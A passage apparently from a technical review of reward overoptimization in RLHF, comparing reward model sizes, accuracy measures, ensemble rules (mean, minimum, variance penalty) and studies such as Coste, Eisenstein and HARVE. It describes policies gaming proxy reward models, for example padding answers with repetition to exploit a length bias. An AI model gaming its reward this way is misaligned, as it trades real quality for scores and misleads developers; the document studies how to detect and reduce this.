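| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

How much a larger reward model helped depended on the generator. For FLUX.1-dev, the 1B reward model produced more than half of the total gain. Seedream-3.0 gained almost nothing with the 1B model but 10.7 points with the 26B one. Video generation also improved with reward model size. Raters compared videos from before and after training, and the share judged better minus the share judged worse rose from 28% with the 1B model to 49% with the 26B one.

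Wu and colleagues go further and claim that their large reward models resist reward hacking, because the 26B model still gave images varied scores late in training, while the smallest models gave nearly every image a similar score. Similar scores suggest that the generator has settled on one kind of image, but varied scores show only that the reward model can still distinguish between images, and people might not agree with its scores. Human ratings at several points in training would have settled the matter, but the study reports only the final ones. It therefore provides good evidence that larger reward models lead to better images, but only weak evidence that they delay a decline in image quality.

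An earlier study of language models, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), found smaller benefits. It trained a 9B policy with 9B and 32B reward models that had learned from the same data. The policy initially averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science and programming. With PPO and four sampled answers per prompt, it reached 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger one. With 16 answers per prompt, the scores were 53.0 and 53.6, so more sampling narrowed the gap between the two reward models.

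On AlignBench, which measures how well answers suit general human preferences, the 9B reward model had a clear advantage over the 32B model. The 32B model did better on the reasoning tasks, which had labels for whether an answer was correct. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted the noise in the preference labels. This explanation makes sense, but they did not test it, for example by training both reward models on cleaner preferences. The later results on ArenaHard and on images show that the problem is not universal.

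Using these reward models to choose among finished answers improved results considerably more than using them to train the policy. Training therefore loses some of the benefit of a better reward model, and an even larger reward model might not recover it.

### Accuracy is a poor guide

Greater accuracy may not explain why larger reward models help. Raychev and colleagues compared reasoning judges with answer-only judges of the same size. On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings; the exception was the smallest policy (0.6B). Averaged over all eight settings, the peak was 126 Elo higher with the answer-only judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 Elo by the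 end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

The same thing happened with versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps of its training and used the saved versions to train policies. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the one from step 300. Size and verdict format can't explain this difference, because both versions share them.

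In the size sweep, accuracy and size mostly rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. These two comparisons hold size constant, and in both of them higher accuracy often came with a worse policy. The claim that size helps because it raises accuracy therefore needs separate evidence. A developer might save money by using a small judge that reasons or trains for longer to match a large one's accuracy, but these experiments give no assurance that the resulting policy would be as good.

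Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the mismatch, though they did not measure how much each part contributes. Accuracy counts every error equally, but in DPO a wrong verdict pushes the policy in the opposite direction from a right one, and the damage depends on which pair the judge got wrong. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train very different policies. Accuracy tests also use stories written by people, while training uses stories written by an increasingly optimized policy. Finally, judges differ in which pairs they give inconsistent verdicts on, so different pairs are dropped.

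They also suggest that the reasoning judges' training could be at fault. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, so a judge might have learned reasoning that leads to the right verdict on ordinary stories but fails on unusual ones.

The gold judge may also favor the answer-only proxies because it is an answer-only model itself. On unfamiliar stories, both might revert to preferences they had before fine-tuning, and some of the answer-only advantage would then come from those shared preferences. Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold judge with the original 32B model on human stories and on stories from early and late in training, but they have not done this.

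A second judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, compared stories from the best answer-only and reasoning checkpoints, using 40 prompts for the policies trained by 4B judges and 40 for those trained by 14B judges. The answer-only policies won 42 of the 80 comparisons, an inconclusive result with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. They won 17 of 40 (43%) with the 4B judges and 25 of 40 (63%) with the 14B judges, whereas the gaps in gold rating would predict about 69% and 82%. Those gaps are themselves uncertain, and the second judge followed different instructions, but the result suggests that the gold judge may exaggerate the answer-only advantage. It gives even less support to the idea that the more accurate reasoning judges train better policies.

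Other work had already cast doubt on accuracy as a measure of reward models that output a number. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic setting to test how differences in accuracy affected the optimized policy. They found a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. They also warn that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimization. The 2022 study had raised the hope that reward models could be compared by held-out loss instead of a full optimization run. These findings weaken that hope, although loss and accuracy are different measures.

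Public benchmarks have the same limitation. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team found that scores on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, were broadly informative but did not always predict which reward model would train the best policy. Most of their reward models scored above 90, and the team thought small differences at that level mattered less than how easily a policy could exploit each model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for better benchmark designs by checking benchmark results against the overoptimization each reward model allowed, but they advise designers to treat the degree of overoptimization as a useful tool rather than the end goal.

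### Accuracy on unfamiliar examples

Accuracy might be more informative if the test examples were unlike the reward model's training data. In the *RewardDance* experiments, the 4B reward model was less accurate than the 2B one on familiar pairs but more accurate on unfamiliar pairs, and Seedream-3.0 scored much higher when trained with it. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is the better predictor. The evidence is limited because the experiments tested only five reward models, and both accuracy on unfamiliar pairs and image quality rose with model size. The 4B and 8B models were also equally accurate on unfamiliar pairs, yet Seedream-3.0 scored two points higher when trained with the 8B model.

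*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent study of video reward models, also found that size mattered mainly on unfamiliar videos, which came from other companies' generators. It compared models with 1B, 8B and 14B parameters on two tasks. One was to spot deformed subjects and impossible physics, and the other was to check whether a video matched its prompt.

| Reward model | Physics and deformity: accuracy | Physics and deformity: margin | Match to prompt: accuracy | Match to prompt: margin |
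|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.7% | 2.95 | 58.5% | 0.33 |
| 8B | 81.4% | 5.51 | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| 14B | 81.7% | 5.19 | 65.3% | 0.71 |

The margin is how much higher the reward model scores good videos than bad ones, on average. Most of the improvement came between 1B and 8B. From 8B to 14B, accuracy rose only a little and the margin shrank on both tasks. Lian and colleagues took this as a sign that the 14B model might be overfitting and needed more data. On familiar videos, accuracy rose by less than three percentage points over the whole range.

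They did not train a video generator with each size, so the table can't show which reward model is most useful. Another of their experiments shows that reward models with almost the same accuracy can differ in usefulness. Two reward models trained with different loss functions had accuracies of 78.5% and 78.3%. The generator trained with the first scored 0.33 on an automatic measure of motion quality, and the one trained with the second scored 0.12. The second reward model had a smaller margin, which Lian and colleagues think left it unable to distinguish videos of similar quality.

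If they are right, the 14B model could be worse for training than the 8B one despite its higher accuracy. But the margin can't be the whole explanation, because their training method divides the rewards in each group by their spread, so shrinking every difference by the same proportion would have no effect. The result could depend on whether the reward model still ranks good videos correctly against each other, which the average margin between good and bad videos doesn't measure.

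A harder kind of test uses answers designed to fool the reward model. *HARVE* (2026) compares eight open reward models, from 0.6B to 20B parameters, on pairs of one good answer and one "hacked" answer. On average, each model preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but each had weak spots. In a category called hedge stripping, one 3B model chose the good answer only 21% of the time, and an 8B model only 40%. In most categories, the 20B model did worse than some 3B and 8B models. The models come from different developers and learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, a developer choosing among existing reward models can't assume that the largest will be the hardest to exploit.

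## Scoring with several reward models and penalizing disagreement

A developer who can't tell which reward model will be hardest to exploit can train several, score every answer with all of them, and lower the reward when the scores differ. Coste and colleagues were the first to study this defense against overoptimization in language models, and they reported that it nearly eliminated the problem, but later comparisons have been much less favorable.

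### Why disagreement can be a warning

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to give similar scores to answers like those in the comparisons. Training does not force their scores to match on other answers, where the scores depend partly on accidents such as the random starting weights. Similarly, curves fitted to the same points run close together among the points and spread apart beyond them. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) therefore treats disagreement within an ensemble as a proxy for inputs outside the training data.

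Reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* sorted a policy's answers by whether they contained any token that was very improbable given the reward model's training data. The researchers paired each answer with one from the starting policy and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. In three runs, the models agreed on 76%, 72% and 75% of pairs when the policy's answer had no such token, but on only 58%, 62% and 59% when it had one. Guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar answers also became more common during training.

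This experiment didn't measure disagreement, so it leaves open whether disagreement within an ensemble would reveal the problem. A 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving is more discouraging. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), they trained reward models on resampled versions of the same data and found that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. They attributed this partly to the members' similarity, since all of them came from one language model. An ensemble could still be useful despite this weak relationship across ordinary answers, because an optimizer picks out the highest-scoring ones. It would only have to flag the few badly overrated answers that would otherwise win.

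### Three rules for combining the scores

Suppose an ensemble has k reward models, and model i gives an answer the score Rᵢ. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the k scores into one reward:

mean: R = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

minimum: R = the lowest Rᵢ

variance penalty: R = mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

The minimum rule is called worst-case optimization, and the variance penalty is called uncertainty-weighted optimization. The constant λ sets how much the variance lowers the reward. The mean is not a conservative rule, because averaging only dilutes one member's overestimate, which still raises the reward.

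In this example, five reward models score two answers. Answer A scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Answer B scores 4.0 from one model but only 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 from the others. The variance is 0.004 for A and 1.964 for B.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 1.200 | B |
| Minimum | 0.900 | 0.400 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.218 | A |
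| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 1.0036 | B |

With the variance penalty, A scores higher than B only when λ exceeds about 0.102. A weak penalty can therefore still train the policy toward an answer that only one ensemble member rates highly.

The minimum and the variance penalty also differ when one member gives an unusually low score. Suppose four members score an answer 1.5 and the fifth scores it 0.3. The minimum is 0.3, which ranks the answer below A, while the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives it 1.145 and ranks it above A. The minimum gives the better ranking if the low score reflects a real fault, but it leads to rejecting a good answer if the low score is a mistake. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can reduce performance somewhat for this reason, but it has no constant to tune.

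They also argue that the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, which is slightly too strong. If the condition holds for every answer, the minimum never exceeds the true reward, so a high score guarantees a true reward at least that high. But the policy could still raise its score while lowering the true reward, by moving from an answer with a true reward of 3 and a minimum of 1 to an answer where both are 2. The condition also fails whenever every member overestimates the reward of the same answer.

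Both conservative rules depend on how the reward models' scores are scaled. If one member's scores were all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum would nearly always be that member's score, so the members need a common zero. The variance is in squared units, so doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty. A λ that works in one study may therefore be too strong or too weak in another.

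Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the lowest scores but pays a cost for moving away from equal weights. If t is the price per nat of that shift, the resulting reward is

R = −t log((1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/t))

When t is very large, the adversary keeps the weights equal and R is the mean. When t approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and R is the minimum. In between, R is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2t, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2t).

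The approximation can be harsher than the formula it comes from. For answer B with t = 1, the full formula gives 0.713 and the variance penalty gives 0.218. The penalized score is lower than any of the five scores, so no weighting of them could produce it. The variance penalty treats a score far above the rest the same as one far below, whereas the adversary shifts weight toward low scores. Five scores are also too few to estimate a variance well. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% of the variance, though they still recommend the variance penalty as the default because the terms it leaves out are even harder to estimate.

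They also propose setting t equal to the strength of the KL penalty so that developers don't have to tune λ, though they note that the two need not be equal. But Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01, which would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they preferred for best-of-n. Answer B would then score −97 with the variance penalty and 0.416 with the full formula. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for variances that don't measure uncertainty accurately, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

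The minimum rule can also be used without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies, computes the reward each one implies, and takes the lowest.

### The 2023 experiment

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of the 2022 study but used open models. The policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models. They made the proxies from Pythia models of the same size or smaller, replacing the part that predicts words with one that outputs a single score, which left proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter gold model was trained on human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and preference data.

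Each proxy trained for five passes over gold-labeled answer pairs for 46,000 prompts, with either none or a quarter of the labels reversed. The proxies agreed with held-out labels 60% to 75% of the time. An ensemble normally had five proxies that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

Coste and colleagues trained every ensemble member on all the data because reward models trained on less data had a higher validation loss and performed worse. Training each member on a different part of the data might have made the members more varied.

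The researchers compared the ensemble with a single reward model. They optimized against each of the five members separately and averaged the results, so the baseline represents a typical member rather than the best one.

### Best-of-n: higher scores and little decline

With 44M proxies, neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, with or without label noise. The mean rule did overoptimize when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three rules beat the single reward models on final gold score, by up to about 30% without noise and 75% with it. (The abstract gives the largest improvement as 70%.)

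These percentages refer to the gold score at 12,500 samples, not the peak score. With label noise, the gold scores for single reward models had already begun to fall by then, so part of the 75% comes from avoiding that decline. Without noise, there was little decline to avoid. Coste and colleagues say overoptimization was difficult to observe with the amount of best-of-n sampling they could run, and they added noise partly to make it visible. The noise-free result therefore supports the claim that an ensemble picks better answers more strongly than the claim that it prevents overoptimization.

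The improvement also looks smaller when measured prompt by prompt. The gold model scored the minimum rule's answer higher than the single reward model's on 57.1% of prompts without noise and 58.3% with noise. The figures for the variance penalty were 57.2% and 58.2%. Gains of 75% and 30% in average score thus correspond to nearly the same win rate. A percentage gain in gold score depends on where the score's zero is, and a few very bad answers can lower the average without affecting many comparisons.

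Some of the five single reward models were overoptimized and others were not, and validation loss did not predict which. In one set of runs, the model with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while models with lower losses were. Part of an ensemble's value may simply be that the developer no longer has to rely on a single seed.

### PPO: a smaller KL penalty is enough

PPO was a harder test, and without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the decline in gold score with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop the decline, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold score.

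For their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues used the KL penalty that gave each method its best final gold score. With noisy labels, this penalty was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the other methods. A developer without a gold model couldn't choose the penalty this way. But the conservative rules should be less sensitive to a poor choice, because they matched or beat the average single reward model at every penalty tested, and their advantage was largest when the penalty was small.

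When Coste and colleagues extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensemble policies stayed close to their best gold score. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, but the long run used only 44M-parameter proxy reward models and one policy, which is too narrow a basis for such a general claim. Ensembles also helped when 35% of the labels were wrong.

In one sample, the PPO policy trained against a single reward model was asked for the closest airport to Seattle. It named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub and a popular destination. Coste and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the reward model had learned to favor long answers regardless of content. The policy trained with the variance penalty did not repeat itself, but it said the airport was 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

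Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO:

| Rule | Change in variance, no label noise | Change in variance, 25% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Almost tripled | Grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, which was already much higher |
| Variance penalty | Small increase | About 20% increase, with λ = 0.1 |

The growth in disagreement under the mean rule is the more informative result. That rule neither rewards nor punishes disagreement, yet the policy drifted toward answers that the members disagreed about, as one would expect if it was exploiting individual members' mistakes. The small increase under the variance penalty is less informative because the policy was trained to keep the variance down, which it could do by finding either better answers or answers that all five members overrated. The gold scores suggest that in these runs it mostly found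 better ones.

In experiments with 44M proxies, neither of the method's settings needed careful tuning. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well.

### Do the gains survive in larger reward models?

Coste and colleagues describe the gains from ensembles as "orthogonal" to the gains from larger reward models, meaning a developer can have both. The most precise evidence is how often the gold model preferred answers from each policy optimized against an ensemble to answers from a policy optimized against a single reward model of the same size. All figures below are percentages from runs with 25% label noise.

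| Rule | Best-of-n, 7M | Best-of-n, 44M | Best-of-n, 1.3B | PPO, 7M | PPO, 44M | PPO, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7 | 57.8 | 72.3 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| Minimum | 58.8 | 58.3 | 71.2 | 57.9 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| Variance penalty | 61.3 | 58.2 | 73.8 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |

The conservative rules' advantage doesn't shrink at 1.3B. Under PPO, they won about 63% of comparisons at both 44M and 1.3B. Under best-of-n, their win rate rose from 58% to more than 70%. Differences between the five single reward models can't explain that increase, because the standard deviation across them was about one percentage point for best-of-n. It was about three points for PPO, so the smaller differences in the PPO columns are uncertain.

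At 1.3B, the mean did almost as well as the conservative rules under best-of-n, so most of that gain came from averaging rather than from penalizing disagreement. Hou and colleagues suspected in their own experiments that a larger reward model had overfitted noisy preference labels. If the 1.3B proxies also overfitted, each in a different way, averaging five of them would help more than averaging five smaller ones, but nobody has checked this. Under PPO, the conservative rules beat the mean by about seven points at 7M and 1.3B, but by only two or three points at 44M, where the mean had its stronger KL penalty.

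The 1.3B figures for PPO come from runs of 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. The policy changed more slowly when it trained against the larger reward model, and the ensemble's advantage was less clear at 3,000 steps. The advantage became clearer at higher KL divergences, which the policy mostly reached later in training. The comparison across sizes therefore mixes different training lengths, and an ensemble of large reward models may help little in a short run.

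These results show that ensembles still helped when the reward model was nearly as large as the policy, but three sizes are too few to establish that the gain is independent of size. The gain could be constant, grow, or peak and then shrink. The win rate also measures only how often an ensemble did better, so the gain in gold score could shrink with size even if the win rate holds steady.

The baselines also change from column to column, so the table doesn't show whether five 44M reward models beat one larger model. A fair test would compare the ensemble with a single reward model of the same total size, about 220 million parameters, which Coste and colleagues did not train. The largest ensemble, with five 1.3B members, has 6.5 billion parameters in total, almost as many as the gold model. Every run used the same 1.4B policy, so the results don't show how a larger policy would affect the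 gains.

In another set of runs, with 44M proxies, the researchers varied the amount of training data and again found that ensembles helped at each amount. They asked others to repeat the work on different data sets and with larger language models.

### Later comparisons

The study of behavior-supported regularization included the minimum and the variance penalty among its baselines. It used a 7B policy and ensembles of four proxies, which again differed only in their random seeds. The proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on data labeled by an 8B gold model. At best, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, and the gold scores of most baselines still fell as their proxy scores rose.

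Answers stayed shorter under the minimum rule, but under the variance penalty they grew until they approached the maximum length, just as they did under ordinary PPO. All four members may have overvalued length to a similar degree, in which case long answers would not have raised the variance much and the penalty would have done little to stop them.

The same researchers tried the minimum rule without a gold model. They trained a 7B reward model directly on a public preference dataset and used OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy to the starting policy.

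| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the minimum rule | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behavior-supported method | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Ordinary PPO made the policy worse than its starting point, and the minimum rule prevented this. But the policy ended barely better than it started, so the rule's main benefit was avoiding harm. In another test, on AlpacaFarm data with a 1.1B proxy, the minimum rule did overoptimize, and the decline came earlier than in the main experiments. The researchers attributed this to the smaller data set, which had made the proxy less accurate.

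It is hard to say why the rules worked so much better in 2023, because the studies differed in several ways that could matter. The later study's policy was five times as large, but its proxies were also much closer to the policy in size than the earlier 44M proxies were. It trained the policy with a learning rate ten times as high. It treated the KL penalty as a separate baseline, whereas Coste and colleagues needed a small penalty alongside the ensemble to stop the decline completely.

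Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) report a more clearly negative result in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a half-billion-parameter policy without a KL penalty and scored it with a separate, larger gold reward model. Their own method rewards the policy for staying close to the best alternative under any plausible reward, instead of preparing for the worst possible score. They averaged their figures over five seeds.

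| Method | Peak gold score | KL at the peak (nats) | Proxy–gold gap at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 | 1.53 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 | 1.61 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 36 | 1.67 |
| Behavior-supported method | 0.96 | 42 | 1.88 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 1.43 | 32 | 1.10 |

Both ensembles peaked later than PPO with a single reward model, but at a lower gold score and with a wider gap. They peaked earlier and lower than GRPO. Penalizing variance raised the peak slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00, but not enough to match the single reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case makes a policy too cautious to use what the proxy gets right. This can't explain why the mean, which is not a cautious rule, did even worse.

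The two sets of findings do not directly conflict. Coste and colleagues mostly reported final scores, and an ensemble with a lower peak could finish ahead of a single reward model whose score declines steeply. They also found that the conservative rules needed a small KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues left out. The lower peak is still a serious problem for a developer who can stop training at about the right time.

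Both later studies introduced a rival method and used ensembles as a baseline, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors. Uneven tuning may affect the results considerably. The behavior-supported method, for example, came first in the study that proposed it, but in the comparison by Wang and colleagues it peaked well below ordinary PPO and slightly below the variance penalty.

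## Errors that every member of an ensemble shares

An ensemble can catch an error only if some of its members don't make it. Suppose the five reward models in the earlier example score a third answer, C, at 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, when a fair score would be 0.5. The minimum is 2.9. The variance is 0.004, the same as for answer A, which the models scored at about 1. Every rule therefore gives C a much higher reward than A, and training moves the policy toward answers like C.

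A simple model shows how much error an ensemble can remove. Split member i's error into a part c that all members share and a part uᵢ of its own:

eᵢ = c + uᵢ

Let σ² be the variance of each member's error and ρ the correlation between any two members' errors. If all these parts are independent of each other, c has variance ρσ² and each uᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging k scores leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the separate parts by k:

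variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging five models reduces it only to 84%, and adding more models can't bring it below 80%.

Measuring disagreement doesn't help with the error that remains after averaging. The expected variance among the k scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, or 16% of σ² when ρ = 0.8 and k = 5, and this is exactly the part that averaging removes. The minimum rule has the same weakness. The lowest of the errors c + uᵢ is c plus the lowest uᵢ, so the reward still includes all of the shared error c.

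*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. If every member gives an answer 3 points, the answer may deserve 3, or it may deserve 1 and every member has overrated it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as a human rating or a test that checks the answer. A stronger model is an imperfect substitute for this evidence, because its own random errors look like an error that all the members share. Comparing the members with two outside judges solves this problem only if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors.

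The same paper bounds how far best-of-n can overrate the answer it selects, ignoring any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the errors don't have heavy tails, the bound is proportional to √(σ² log n), where σ² is the variance of the ensemble's average error. Compared with a single model, averaging five members lowers the bound by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.8.

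### Does disagreement follow error?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured the weak link between disagreement and error mentioned earlier. They trained their ensembles on people's choices between summaries. Each member started with a randomly initialized scoring layer and learned from its own random half of the comparisons.

After 4,096 labels, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by ensemble disagreement were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

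To find out why, they trained one reward model on all the human data and used it as the labeler, which gave them the correct preference probability for every pair. They could then check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error rank. Giving each member different data made no significant difference.

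Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members share errors because they all start from the same pretrained model. They proposed pretraining several language models separately, but did not try it.

### Five pretrainings, five fine-tunings

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran that experiment at Google. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

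A pretrain ensemble consists of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. A finetune ensemble consists of five reward models that share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Coste and colleagues used finetune ensembles.

There were three tasks:

- Summarizing Reddit posts, with reward models trained on human preferences.
- Replying helpfully in a dialogue, also with human preferences.
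- Summarizing news articles accurately. These reward models learned from examples labeled for whether one text follows from another, and they rewarded summaries that the article supported.

The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for the summaries and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for the dialogue. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data as the others, scored the results. Its errors might resemble theirs, so the team also used the large version of PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, to choose between answers from the optimized and starting policies. Neither evaluator is a gold reward model, because people provided the preference labels.

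The team also had to give the members' scores a common zero. Bradley–Terry training allows a reward model to add a different constant to its scores for each prompt, so correcting each member's overall average would not be enough. If three members add 0, 10 and −10 on some prompt, the median will nearly always be the first member's score and the minimum the third's, regardless of how the other members rank the answers.

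Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the training loss for each pair of answers A and B:

0.01 × (r(x, A) + r(x, B))²

A pair scored 7 and 5 gets a penalty of 1.44, while a pair scored 1 and −1 gets none, even though both have the same difference and so the same predicted preference. Training therefore pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores toward zero. The factuality reward models didn't need the penalty because they were trained on individually labeled examples.

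### Equal accuracy, different rewards

The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected.

In the experiment that measured this, one reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries and the others scored its choice. The table shows how much the average reward rose compared with a single random summary.

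| Reward model size | Gain according to the model that chose | According to models with the same pretraining | According to models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770M | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3B | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Some of the drop from the first column is expected whenever a winner is picked by a noisy score. But the gain was larger when measured by models with the same pretraining as the model that picked the winner than when measured by the others, which suggests that models with the same pretraining shared some of its errors. The difference was 0.21 at 220M, 0.40 at 770M and 0.28 at 3B, so it did not disappear with scale.

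As training went on, PPO increased the disagreement between the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

### How much each kind of ensemble gained

Both kinds of ensemble beat the average single reward model under best-of-n, and pretrain ensembles improved on it more. The table shows how often the larger T5 evaluator rated the selected answer above one from the starting policy. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

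| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The gains from a pretrain ensemble ranged from 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points and did not consistently shrink or grow with size.

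These figures also allow a comparison that Coste and colleagues did not make, between an ensemble and a single model about as large as all its members combined. Five separately pretrained 770M models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, did about as well as a single 3B model on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on dialogue (79.2% against 77.9%). Five 220M models, with 1.1 billion parameters, did worse than a single 770M model on both tasks. So an ensemble of small models was at best roughly equivalent to one larger model, and it kept up on summaries only when its members were pretrained separately.

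Penalizing disagreement among ensemble members added little. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly with the smallest reward models on summaries, raising the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. Most of the benefit came from averaging, as in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs with their largest proxies.

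PPO moved the policy much further and made the decline visible. The team trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty. Each cell below gives the best final reward at any penalty, then the final reward at the weakest penalty tested, both as scored by the T5 evaluator. A lower second number means the heaviest optimization went too far. The ensembles again used the mean.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
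|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | −0.40 / −1.78 | −0.39 / −1.31 | −0.34 / −0.82 |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 1.51 / 1.43 | 1.66 / 1.56 | 2.04 / 2.04 |
| Reddit summaries | 3B | 1.73 / 1.73 | 2.36 / 2.36 | 2.37 / 2.37 |
| Dialogue | 220M | 1.43 / −0.35 | 1.50 / 0.04 | 1.75 / 1.22 |
| Dialogue | 770M | 1.83 / 1.51 | 2.20 / 2.20 | 2.29 / 2.29 |
| Dialogue | 3B | 2.32 / 2.25 | 2.56 / 2.56 | 2.65 / 2.65 |

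With 220M reward models, every method overoptimized, though the decline was smallest with the pretrain ensemble. On summaries, a single 770M model reduced the decline more than any ensemble of 220M models. At 770M and 3B, the pretrain ensembles showed no decline by this measure.

On summaries at 3B, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same with the mean rule, but with the median the pretrain ensemble scored higher, 2.43 to 2.21. The table is an imperfect comparison because policies trained with the same penalty can end at different KL divergences. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against divergence, the pretrain ensembles did consistently better.

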